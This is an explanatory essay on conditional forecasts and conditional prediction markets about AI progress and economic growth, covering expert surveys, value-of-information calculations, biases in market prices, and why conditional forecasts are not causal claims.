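Every row is consistent, but the medians of the two branches imply 3.5%, while the median overall forecast is 3%. Such gaps can grow when forecasts are widely spread, as the AI experts' forecasts were. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 3.1% to 10.0%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists.

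The calculation also averages the probabilities separately from the growth forecasts, which ignores any connection between them. Economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability than the median economist did also expected more growth from it by 2050, 4.0% compared with 3.3%. The check is approximate even for a single person, because participants gave the middle of their range for growth rather than the average, and the two differ if there is a small chance of a boom.

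Karger and colleagues' test of each person's arithmetic was very lenient. Under their formula, they would query an overall forecast of 2.5% only if the branches implied a figure above 15% or below −10%. A second test had more effect. It required the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest of the three branches, and the researchers dropped answers that still failed it. This removed five of the 69 economists and 115 of the 401 members of the public from the 2050 growth results. The researchers had not invited the public to correct their answers. The close match for the economists is therefore reassuring about the group, but it is weak evidence that each of them reasoned consistently.

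### What had already arrived

The same three scenarios had drawn criticism before Karger and colleagues published. They were also used in LEAP, a monthly survey whose first results Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critic objected that even the slow scenario described something close to human-level AI, which left no option for people who expected AI to stagnate. The critic added that calling such an advanced future "slow" might raise everyone's expectations. Thinking Aides' *Groupthink* makes the same complaint about the economic survey, and doubts that members of the public could sensibly predict what an imaginary panel would conclude.

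Murphy, a co-author of both surveys, replied that the slow scenario covers anything slower, since participants choose the best match, not an exact one. The team had tried versions that described current abilities, but longer questions tire participants and add new errors. A report author also noted that some people held the opposite view, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

By December 2026, that view had become much more plausible for mental work. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, so it would succeed at more than half of METR's eight-hour tasks, which is roughly the slow scenario's standard for software. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, though, and OpenAI's internal data suggested much shorter horizons in real work. In mathematics, AI has clearly gone further than the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves hard problems in new ways. Murphy and colleagues reported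 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, arrived in November 2026. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also judges that AI already works with high autonomy and surpasses experts in some domains.

The critic pointed out in December 2025, however, that Metaculus users did not expect household robots able to do various chores until mid-2032, whereas the slow scenario has robots handling dishwashers in some homes by 2030. A panel in 2030 could therefore still choose "slow" if it gave enough weight to robots, even if AI were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century. The survey's slow scenario is best read today as a forecast for a world where AI is strong at mental work and weak at physical work, which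 may not be what the economists pictured.

A second criticism was that LEAP's report presented answers as probabilities when the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The two can be very different. For example, a participant who is certain that the panel will split 30%, 48% and 22%, with 48% choosing the moderate scenario, should give that scenario a 100% chance of being chosen most often. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

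Karger and colleagues avoided this mistake by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice. But they displayed results from an earlier survey beside the question. Experts in that survey had predicted that slow would get 29.8% of the vote, moderate 47.9% and rapid 22.3%. Participants may have mistaken these shares for probabilities and adjusted their own answers toward them.

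One advantage of conditional forecasts is that readers can replace outdated probabilities. In LEAP's February 2026 survey, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, yet the two samples' growth forecasts under that scenario were similar, at 3.0% and 3.3% for 2030. If someone now gives the three scenarios probabilities of 5%, 55% and 40%, and keeps the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario, growth in 2050 rises only from 2.6% to 3.0% (0.05 × 2.0 + 0.55 × 2.8 + 0.40 × 3.5). This assumes that the economists would not change those forecasts after seeing what happened in 2026.

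### How much a condition tells a forecaster

Karger and colleagues measured how much the scenarios matter by splitting the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts. The difference between the rapid scenario and the other two combined accounts for only 5.1% of the variance. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, that corresponds to a gap of about one percentage point in average growth, compared with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across all the forecasts. The rest of the variance is in growth within each scenario, where economists' own uncertainty accounts for 78.7% of the total and disagreement among them for 16.1%.

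Nearly all of the 5% comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. A thread quoted by Marginal Revolution attributes the 5% to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but disagreement among the economists about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3% of the total. Learning in 2030 that progress had been rapid would therefore leave most economists nearly as unsure about growth as before, or more unsure, because their forecasts for that scenario are more spread out. They might learn more from another condition, perhaps how quickly firms adopt AI.

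The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such conditions in *Conditional Trees*, a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. It concerned the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. Researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. These events form a tree that branches from the final question. In some cases, the interviewees named events by supposing that another event higher up the tree had happened first.

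The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen. From these estimates the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", the amount by which learning its answer would be expected to change the extinction forecast.

The researchers compared 13 tree questions with the AI questions that had the most forecasters on two platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

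The best tree question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum possible. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, came third with 1.68%. The best platform question scored 0.28%, and one on whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Popular questions about AI milestones were therefore of very little use to these forecasters in judging the risk, though the comparison rests on only eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds. The method is expensive, and the institute recommends writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

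The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most informative, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and about whether AI systems had the goals their developers intended. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely after a serious warning incident. A conditional forecast has to include both the danger such an incident reveals and the precautions it could prompt, and the experts evidently thought the danger would outweigh the precautions.

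### The value of information for Ruth

One version of the measure is called mutual information. It starts from the uncertainty in a probability p, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The information in a condition is the uncertainty about the outcome now, minus the uncertainty that will remain on average once the condition has resolved. For Ruth, whose forecast of high growth is 30% overall, 44% if AI stays on trend and 16% if it does not,

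H(0.30) − [0.50 × H(0.44) + 0.50 × H(0.16)] = 0.881 − 0.812 = 0.069 bits.

Her uncertainty about growth is 0.881 bits, which is the most any condition could remove. Learning whether AI stays on trend would remove 7.9% of it on average. The table compares this condition with two other invented conditions and with the three-way version of the parent question, using the probabilities Ruth gave earlier for slower and faster progress.

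| Condition | Chance of condition | Chance of high growth in each branch | Information (bits) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays on trend | 50% | 44% if yes, 16% if no | 0.069 | 7.9% |
| AI progress is slower, on trend or faster | 44%, 50%, 6% | 10%, 44%, 60% | 0.122 | 13.8% |
| Cheap general-purpose robots go on sale by 2028 | 2% | 90% if yes, 28.8% if no | 0.023 | 2.7% |
| A new model leads a famous benchmark in December 2028 | 50% | 31% if yes, 29% if no | 0.0003 | 0.04% |

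News of the robots would raise Ruth's forecast by 60 percentage points, far more than news that AI had stayed on trend. But the robots are so unlikely that asking about them is only a third as useful to her as asking whether AI will stay on trend. The benchmark question might attract the most forecasters of the four, but it is almost useless to her. Separating slower from faster progress makes the parent question about 75% more informative.

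Value of information measures how much Ruth would learn, but not whether she could use it. A condition that resolves in 2031 can't affect a budget for 2029, however informative it is. Conditions that overlap with the outcome also score well. "Growth exceeds 3% and AI stays on trend" would score very well but explain nothing, so a question writer has to rule out such conditions first.

### Conditional forecasts as a way to state a model

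Markets and crowds work best when people can check one another's reasoning against experience. Hickman's *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* ranks subjects by how well their causes are understood. Subjects like the weather, where scientists understand the mechanism, are at the top. Elections and economic indicators are in the middle, where combining many people's forecasts works well. New technologies and their effects on society are at the bottom, where experts disagree about what causes what. A market price on these bottom subjects averages incompatible theories without showing what they are, and events may not correct it for decades.

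Hickman, who developed the approach with Rajashree Agrawal, proposes using conditional forecasts to draw out those theories. Experts often know a great deal but struggle to express it as probabilities, much as farmers know more about crops than traders do but are no better at trading crop futures. In one example, an expert first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then estimates how likely a related development is, and how likely the event would be with and without it. These estimates imply a 13% chance of the event. The expert can then revise the first number or one of the others, and repeat the exercise for the factors behind each estimate.

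Ruth and her colleague Lena give high growth the same overall chance, but if AI stays on trend, Ruth puts it at 44% and Lena at 70%. Suppose an interviewer also asks them how likely most large firms are to reorganize their work quickly around AI. Both give high growth an 80% chance if firms do this and a 20% chance if they don't. Ruth gives quick reorganization a 40% chance in the on-trend branch, and 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.44. Lena gives it an 83% chance, which yields her 70%. Their whole disagreement in that branch is about how fast firms change, so they can look at data on firms instead of arguing about AI.

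It will not always work this neatly, because people divide up the world differently. One forecaster may treat a government's handling of two crises as one question about competence, while another sees two unrelated questions. A shared questionnaire, like the one Karger and colleagues used, makes everyone use the same categories. Hickman suggests that people instead forecast on each other's trees, which could show that someone has left out a factor.

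There is little evidence yet that this makes forecasts more accurate. At a 2023 conference, Hickman and Agrawal had half the participants write intermediate questions for hard forecasting problems, while the other half judged the questions by making conditional forecasts. Participants found questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative on average than those written by people, without knowing which were which. Hickman describes the test as very small, and it measured how much the questions changed people's forecasts, not whether those forecasts became more accurate.

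Hickman's formula also counts a change of mind as information, even when the condition is irrelevant. Suppose the expert who began at 10% ends up at 13% whether or not the related development happens. The question still scores 0.007 bits, or 1.4% of the maximum, because thinking about it changed the forecast. Scoring questions this way is useful in an interview meant to make people think harder, but it would mislead someone choosing which events to watch.

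## What pushes a conditional price away from the probability

A market price depends on what traders are willing to stake, so it can differ from the probability they would state in a survey. Even if every trader agreed with Ruth that high growth has a 44% chance if AI stays on trend, the called-off bet could trade at 0.40, or even at 0.28, and stay there.

### Money locked up until the condition resolves

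Nobody corrects a price of 0.40, even if the conditional probability is 0.44, because the money would earn more as interest. If AI has a 50% chance of staying on trend, a buyer's expected gain is 0.50 × (0.44 − 0.40), or 2 cents, which is 5% of the 40-cent stake. The exchange holds the stake until at least the end of 2028, and two years at 5% interest would earn about 10%. If the chance of staying on trend were 5%, the expected gain would be only 0.5% of the stake, because the exchange would refund the bet 19 times out of 20.

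In general, let p be the probability the traders believe, c the price, and h the return they give up by locking up their money. Buying is worthwhile only if P(X) × (p − c)/c is greater than h. A seller has to stake 1 − c, so selling is worthwhile only if P(X) × (c − p)/(1 − c) is greater than h. Between the two limits is a range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct. This is the range for p = 0.44, with money that could earn 5% a year elsewhere for two years:

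| Chance of the condition | Exchange pays no interest | Exchange pays 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (an ordinary bet) | 0.40–0.49 | 0.43–0.46 |
| 50% | 0.37–0.54 | 0.41–0.47 |
| 5% | 0.14–0.82 | 0.27–0.66 |

The ranges would be wider still if traders disliked risk. They also extend further towards 50% than away from it. For Ruth's other branch, where she gives high growth a 16% chance, the range without interest is 0.13 to 0.30. Page and Clemen (2013) showed that locked-up money biases prices towards 50% in this way, because the likelier side of a bet requires the larger stake. The bias makes a conditional pair look less informative than it is, since it raises a price that should be 0.16 by more than it moves one that should be 0.44.

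Estimates of the size of this effect vary widely. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) studied Polymarket contracts that were almost sure to pay. For months, a contract paying $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 cost about $0.96, a 4.2% return for waiting. They found that the implied return across many such contracts averaged between 3% and 7% a year, depending on how they chose the contracts. Prices of near-certain outcomes were further below the true frequency when settlement was further off, and adjusting for the implied return removed 48% to 88% of this pattern.

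In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) found a much smaller effect in 400 simulated markets, each with ten AI traders. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away added 0.72 percentage points to the average pricing error, whereas Page and Clemen estimated biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points from real markets. Maresca suggests that some of the apparent error in real markets is ordinary uncertainty about distant events. But the simulated traders all had good information about a single unconditional event, so the result is weak evidence about a branch that will probably end in a refund.

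The obvious remedy is to pay interest on stakes. In Maresca's simulation, this removed about 83% of the added error and raised the share of wealth that traders kept in the long-dated market from 17% to 62%. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to US users whose balance averages at least $250. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected markets, and the 13 listed in March 2026 were all about politics or war. Both companies can change their rates at any time, and both pay on the current value of a position, so a trader whose contracts lose half their value also loses half the interest. As the table shows, interest largely corrects the price when the condition is as likely as not. It helps much less when the condition is unlikely, and it doesn't compensate traders who could earn 10% a year in shares.

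A platform can also let traders use the same stake to bet in every branch, as split tokens do. If exactly one of twenty conditions will happen, each with a 5% chance, a trader who finds a 4-cent error in every branch can again expect to gain 10% of the stake. Polymarket already does something similar for questions with several mutually exclusive answers. Someone who bets against three of Ruth's four futures is sure to collect at least $2, so the platform could release that $2 immediately and leave the trader with a contract on the fourth. Gebele and Matthes found that the combined price of the answers stays closer to $1 in markets with this feature. But sharing a stake helps only traders who bet in several branches, and few people know enough about all of them.

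### When a dollar is worth more in some futures than in others

Even when no money is locked up, a trader may value a dollar more in a poor future than in a rich one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that a price can equal the traders' average belief, but they assumed that the event affected traders' wealth only through the bet. That assumption is reasonable for a football game but not for an economic boom.

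Let a dollar be worth v₁ to traders if X and Y both happen, and v₂ if X happens without Y. With the buyer's gain and loss weighted by these values, a called-off bet is fairly priced at c when

P(X and Y) × v₁ × (1 − c) = P(X without Y) × v₂ × c.

The value of money in futures without X doesn't appear, because the buyer gets a refund there. Dividing both sides by P(X) and rearranging gives

c / (1 − c) = [P(Y|X) / P(not Y|X)] × (v₁ / v₂).

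If money is worth the same in every future with X, then v₁ = v₂ and the price is 0.44. This holds even if on-trend futures are so rich that a dollar is worth far less in them than in other futures. But if a dollar is worth half as much when growth is high as when it isn't, the odds implied by the price fall from 0.44/0.56, or 0.79, to 0.39, and the price falls to about 0.28. Joint contracts give the same answer: (0.22 × ½) / (0.22 × ½ + 0.28) = 0.28. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) gives the general result that probabilities calculated from prices need not match how often things happen.

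The effect is small for Ruth's actual question. Two years of 4% growth instead of 2% leave the economy about 4% larger. Economists often assume a "risk aversion" of 2, which means the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. A dollar would then be worth 0.925 times as much in the high-growth future as in the low-growth one, and the price would be 0.42. People would have to consume 41% more for the value of a dollar to fall by half.

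Explosive growth could push a conditional price below the probability. The economist Charles Jones notes that when risk aversion is 2 or more, the value of extra consumption falls rapidly. Metaculus users put the chance of explosive growth after human-level AI at 59%. Suppose traders shared that belief, had a risk aversion of 2, and expected to consume twice as much if explosive growth happened. A dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to them in that case, and the price would be about 0.26. A reader who took that price for a probability would wrongly conclude that the traders thought explosive growth unlikely.

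The correction may not always have this sign, because the price depends on who trades and how much they would value extra money in an AI boom. In the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one contributor expected extra money to lose value in a boom, while another thought it might gain value because AI could lengthen people's lives. A worker who expects to lose their job in the boom also has a reason to want money then, and might buy the high-growth contract as insurance.

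The prospect of a boom also raises the cost of locking up money. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) studies how explosive growth and extinction would affect markets. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarizes the reasoning: people who expect to be much richer want to borrow now, and people who expect to die want to spend now, so either belief should push interest rates up. The traders who think rapid AI progress is most likely therefore have the most reason to keep their money out of a contract that settles in 2031.

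### Catastrophes that leave nobody to collect

If Y is human extinction, v₁ is zero and so is the fair price, however likely traders think extinction is. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that a bet on extinction can never pay, which pushes traders towards "no". A comment on *AI doom markets* suggests treating such prices as polls in which people with more play money have more votes. Scoring forecasts instead of trading contracts doesn't help, because a forecaster whose score counts only if humanity survives does best by entering 0%.

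A partial catastrophe lowers the price, but not to zero. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance if AI stays on trend, and a dollar won on it is worth a quarter of its usual value because the exchange may have closed or there may be little to buy. The price is then 2.7 cents instead of 10.

Catastrophe can also distort the price on a question that doesn't mention it. Ruth's 0.28 for on-trend futures with low growth might include 0.03 for disasters in which money is useless. Traders would ignore those futures, and the price of high growth would rise to 0.22 / 0.47, or about 0.47. Anyone using that price as the chance of a boom would overestimate it, because the price leaves out the disasters.

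One way around the problem is for the person who doubts the catastrophe to pay first and be repaid with a premium if it doesn't happen. Commenters on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* compared one such bet with taking out a loan, and thought much of its appeal was as a public signal of belief. The terms of such a bet reflect the interest rate and the risk of default as well as the probability of catastrophe.

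Hanson's more elaborate proposal is to trade tickets to a disaster shelter, which stay valuable until the disaster arrives. Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* describes a refuge with years of supplies, where people could buy places long in advance. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each refuge with a "resort" that is equally basic but offers no protection. The number of resort tickets that traders will give for one refuge ticket indicates the danger, and the comparison roughly removes the effects of interest rates and general wealth. Making the tickets valid only if X happens would make this measure conditional on X. Hanson priced a shelter for 36 people for four years at $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year.

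*Bets on an Extreme Future* objects that tickets to shelters work only if the shelters can withstand the disaster, people have time to reach them, and somebody still honors the tickets afterward. An AI takeover might meet none of these conditions. The same essay suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they know more, since those bets at least pay out before the disaster. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* doubts that the payout is the main difficulty. It argues that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct them, which tickets would not fix.

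### Unlikely branches and better-informed traders

Traders who expect a refund have little reason to study an unlikely branch. If the condition has a 5% chance, a sponsor can restore the incentive with a subsidy twenty times as large as an ordinary market would need. The sponsor also gets a refund if the condition isn't met, which limits the expected cost. With Hanson's automated market maker, the larger subsidy raises the sponsor's maximum loss on a yes-or-no question from $69 to $1,386, but there is only a 5% chance that any of it is at risk, so the expected cost is still no more than $69. The sponsor does have to set aside the full $1,386 for two years or more, and traders need larger stakes to take advantage of the subsidy.

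Refunds also affect who trades. Suppose the called-off bet stands at 0.56 on an exchange that pays no interest. Ruth thinks the right price is 0.44 and gives X a 50% chance, so she can expect a 14% return from selling. Lena thinks the right price is 0.70, a larger error, but she gives X only a 20% chance and can expect a 5% return from buying. If both could earn 10% elsewhere, only Ruth trades. The price then mostly reflects the beliefs of people who expect the condition to happen.

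Joint contracts would give Lena a reason to take part, because she could also bet against X. However, they put people who know about growth but not about AI at a disadvantage. Someone selling "X and Y" for 22 cents may be selling to an AI company employee who already knows that progress will stay on trend, in which case the contract is worth 44 cents. Careful sellers therefore ask for a higher price or stay away. A called-off bet protects sellers from this, because knowing about X alone gives nobody an advantage.

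News about the condition can also make the calculated conditional wrong for a while. If AI's chance of staying on trend rises from 50% to 60%, the price of "X and Y" should rise from 0.22 to 0.264. If the price of X is still 0.50, the division gives 53% instead of 44%, although nobody has changed their mind about growth. The overpricing of cheap contracts causes a more lasting error. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that, in data on more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, low-priced ones win far less often than buyers need to break even. "X and Y" never costs more than X, so it is likely to be the more overpriced of the two, which makes the conditional too high.

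A liquid market on X has one clear benefit, which Bailey points out in the comments on *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*. Suppose high growth trades at 0.30 in both branches, and a trader knows only that it is more likely if AI stays on trend. If the trader can trust the market's 50% for X, they can buy two called-off contracts on high growth if X happens and two on low growth if it doesn't, for an expected profit of P(Y|X) − P(Y|not X). That is 28 cents by Ruth's numbers. The trader only needs to know which probability is larger, not what either one is. But if the 50% is wrong, the trade can lose money on average.

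### Manipulation and doubtful rulings

Someone who wants the public to believe that AI will bring a boom could push the conditional price up. Suppose a called-off market runs on Hanson's market maker with b set at $100, and the price starts at the true probability of 0.44. Moving it to 0.60 costs an expected $5.20 if the condition happens. The manipulator gets a refund if it doesn't, so the overall expected cost is $2.60 when P(X) is 0.50 and 26 cents when it is 0.05. The expected reward for correcting the price is just as small. Maresca cites Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), who show that manipulated prices can stay wrong for a long time and that thinner markets are easier to manipulate.

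After an experiment with joint contracts, one Manifold user commented on Bailey's post that they were confident these contracts resist manipulation better because nobody gets their bets back, but doubted whether the advantage would last against more strategic manipulation. The advantage holds against a manipulator who just buys "X and Y". A more careful one can combine joint contracts into a called-off bet and recover the refund, though this takes more money up front. A larger subsidy raises the cost of moving the price, and paying interest attracts more people who might correct it, but neither removes the discount that a manipulator gets in an unlikely branch. The incentive to manipulate the price is greatest when a decision depends on it.

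Traders also have to price the judges' ruling, which may differ from what happened. Suppose the judges misclassify AI progress 10% of the time in either direction. Of the futures they rule "on trend", (0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.08) / 0.50, or 41%, have high growth, compared with 19% in the other branch. The gap between the branches shrinks from 28 percentage points to 22. Clear rules and named judges reduce such errors, but judges could still make them if the measure of AI progress broke down in 2028.

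### Asking panels and AI forecasters instead

All of these distortions come from making people trade. A sponsor can avoid most of them by paying a panel for its forecasts, since panelists stake nothing and can forecast the event itself rather than how the question will be resolved. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

Panel members can also exchange reasons, which prices may not convey. Dawid and Mortera (2018), in *A Note on Prediction Markets*, give an example in which two experts forecast whether two coin tosses match, and each sees a different toss. Each says 50%, learns nothing from the other's 50%, and never changes the forecast, although together they know the answer. An AI engineer and a labor economist could be in the same position if growth depended on a combination of facts that neither could interpret alone. Letting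 traders leave comments, as some markets do, helps, but a trader with valuable information has a reason to withhold it.

AI forecasters are cheaper than either. Alexander reported in November 2026 that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and several companies offer conditional forecasts as a feature. Using them doesn't lock up money, and asking about an unlikely branch costs no more than asking about a likely one. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditionals. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so an AI forecast conditional on rapid progress may be wrong for reasons unrelated to markets.

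### How to read a quoted conditional price

Suppose an exchange that pays 3.5% interest lists a bet on high growth that is called off if AI doesn't stay on trend. The best offer to buy is 0.33 and the best offer to sell is 0.37.

1. Use these two offers and ignore the last trade, which may be weeks old. If the conditional comes from dividing one price by another, take both prices from the same moment.
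2. Look up the chance of the condition and work out which beliefs would leave the price alone. With buying offer B, selling offer S and forgone return h, they run from B − (1 − B) × h/P(X) to S × (1 + h/P(X)). Here h is about 3% over two years. If P(X) is 0.50, the range is 29% to 39%. If P(X) is 0.05, it is 0% to 60%, and the quote is nearly useless.
3. Ask whether a dollar would be worth more or less if the outcome happened, and divide the odds by the ratio. With Ruth's modest 0.925, the range of 29% to 39% becomes about 30% to 41%. For explosive growth or a catastrophe, try several ratios, and disregard the price if winners could not collect.
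4. Check how much money it would take to move the price and whether one trader has moved it recently. In a thin market, an average over several weeks is harder to manipulate.
5. Read the rules for both the condition and the outcome, and estimate how often a ruling might differ from what really happened.
6. Compare the range with a panel's or an AI system's forecast for the same wording. If a panel said 44%, just above this range, a slightly larger allowance for the value of money could explain the difference. If it said 70%, the traders and the panel would probably disagree about growth itself.

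## Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

Even a conditional price that matches traders' beliefs exactly can mislead someone who wants to know what faster AI progress would do. A pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams (1970) shows why. Khoo (2015), in *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, words them as "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains how people can accept the first and reject the second. Somebody killed President Kennedy in 1963, so if it wasn't Lee Harvey Oswald, it was someone else. But as far as anyone knows, Oswald acted alone, so without him nobody would have killed Kennedy that day.

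A person judging "someone else did" keeps everything known about 1963, including Kennedy's death, and works out what else must be true if Oswald was innocent. A person judging "someone else would have" goes back to just before Oswald's shot, removes it, and works out what would have happened next. Ruth reached her 44% in the first way, by imagining that she learns in 2029 that AI stayed on trend and revising her other beliefs to fit. A government deciding whether to help AI stay on trend needs the second kind of judgment, because it needs to know what would happen if it changed the pace of AI.

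The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y|do X) for the probability of Y if something from outside brought X about and left X's usual causes as they are. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, describes do X as the smallest hypothetical intervention that would make X true. Only X and whatever responds to it may change. Everyday language has no such rule. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, one speaker might claim that Caesar, put in charge of the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb, and another that he would have used catapults, when they disagree only about what to hold fixed.

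### An investment boom behind both

Suppose Ruth arrived at her forecasts by thinking about an investment boom, Z, that may be under way in 2027. She gives it a 50% chance. A boom would pay for chips and data centers, so she thinks AI has an 80% chance of staying on trend with one and a 20% chance without. It would also help the rest of the economy, whatever happened to AI. Her full set of beliefs is:

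| Future | Probability | Chance of high growth | Probability of this future with high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, AI stays on trend | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Boom, AI leaves the trend | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| No boom, AI stays on trend | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| No boom, AI leaves the trend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

These beliefs add up to her usual 44% and 16%, a gap of 28 points. Yet staying on trend raises the chance of high growth by only 10 points, whether there is a boom (from 40% to 50%) or not (from 10% to 20%). The other 18 points come from the boom, which raises the chance of high growth by 30 points and is present in 80% of on-trend futures but only 20% of the rest. The difference between 80% and 20% is 60 percentage points, and 60% of 30 is 18.

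To find the causal figure directly, start by splitting the futures in which someone keeps AI on trend according to whether there is a boom:

P(Y|do X) = P(Y|do X, Z) × P(Z|do X) + P(Y|do X, not Z) × P(not Z|do X).

Keeping AI on trend through 2028 can't change whether a boom was under way in 2027, so P(Z|do X) is just P(Z), or 0.50. Next, Ruth believes that once she knows about the boom, nothing else links AI's pace to growth except the effect of AI itself. It then makes no difference whether AI stayed on trend of its own accord or because someone intervened, so P(Y|do X, Z) equals P(Y|X, Z), and likewise without a boom. With both replacements,

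P(Y|do X) = P(Y|X, Z) × P(Z) + P(Y|X, not Z) × P(not Z) = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.35.

The same calculation for AI leaving the trend gives 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.25, so the causal gap is 10 percentage points.

This is the adjustment formula. Its right-hand side contains no "do", so anyone with the ordinary conditional probabilities can compute it. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) describes eliminating the "do" as the goal of Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting such expressions. The ordinary conditional probability uses the same two chances of high growth and differs only in the weights. Among on-trend futures the boom has a weight of 0.80, so the ordinary conditional probability is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.44.

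The formula depends on Ruth's belief that the boom is the only common cause, and no price for a contract on X and Y could confirm it. Each of these three accounts fits her original table of four futures:

| Why AI's pace and growth go together | Forecasts given AI's pace (on trend, off trend) | Forecasts if someone sets AI's pace (on trend, off trend) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's pace affects growth, and they have no common cause | 44%, 16% | 44%, 16% |
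| AI's pace affects growth, and a boom affects both | 44%, 16% | 35%, 25% |
| A boom affects both, and AI's pace does nothing | 44%, 16% | 30%, 30% |

In the bottom row, the chance of high growth is about 53% with a boom and 7% without one, regardless of AI progress. Traders who held these three views would agree on every price but disagree about whether a government should try to speed AI up.

### Two early warnings

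*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which the condition has no effect. American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and they consult a market on whether North Korea will then attack a US city with a nuclear weapon. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. The North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, keeps power in four of them, and North Korea attacks in two of those four, whoever is president. The probability of an attack is therefore 2/7 whichever candidate is made to win.

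But Clinton wins in three of the seven states and Bush in four, with one attack in each group. The market prices therefore imply a 1/3 chance of an attack given Clinton and 1/4 given Bush, because Kim's survival makes both a Clinton victory and an attack more likely. Traders are right to trade at these prices even though they all know that the choice of president has no effect on the chance of an attack, because the contracts pay according to what happens. Adjusting for Kim's survival gives the correct probability for either candidate: 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7.

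One commenter objected that the gap disappears if Kim's fate is known before the election, since the chance of an attack is then 1/2 under either candidate if Kim is in power and zero if he isn't. Anders_H replied that the problem arises for people who trade before they learn Kim's fate. Ruth is in a similar position now because she doesn't know whether there will be a boom. By the end of 2027 she will know, and her two conditional forecasts will be either 50% and 40% or 20% and 10%. The gap will be 10 points in both cases, which matches the causal effect. Waiting solves her problem only because the boom is the single common cause and everyone can see it.

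Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, argued more generally that conditional markets have the same weaknesses as observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without controlling it. A play-money market in 2022 implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. A no-fly zone might well be dangerous, since NATO and Russian planes could clash. But declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might also send tanks. The difference between the two probabilities therefore doesn't measure how much the zone itself would raise the risk.

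In another of Dynomight's examples, the outcome influences the condition. Suppose a climate treaty has no effect on emissions, but rising emissions frighten voters into demanding one. Emissions would then be higher in scenarios with the treaty, and a careless reader of the market would conclude that the treaty raised them.

### How this applies to the pace of AI

Many things besides a boom could help both AI and growth, such as low interest rates, cheap electricity or an influx of skilled workers. These make the gap between conditional forecasts larger than the causal effect of AI. Other things could make the gap smaller. Military rivalry, for example, might lead governments to spend heavily on AI while it disrupts trade, so that AI stays on trend but growth is weak. The gap therefore isn't a safe upper limit on the effect of AI.

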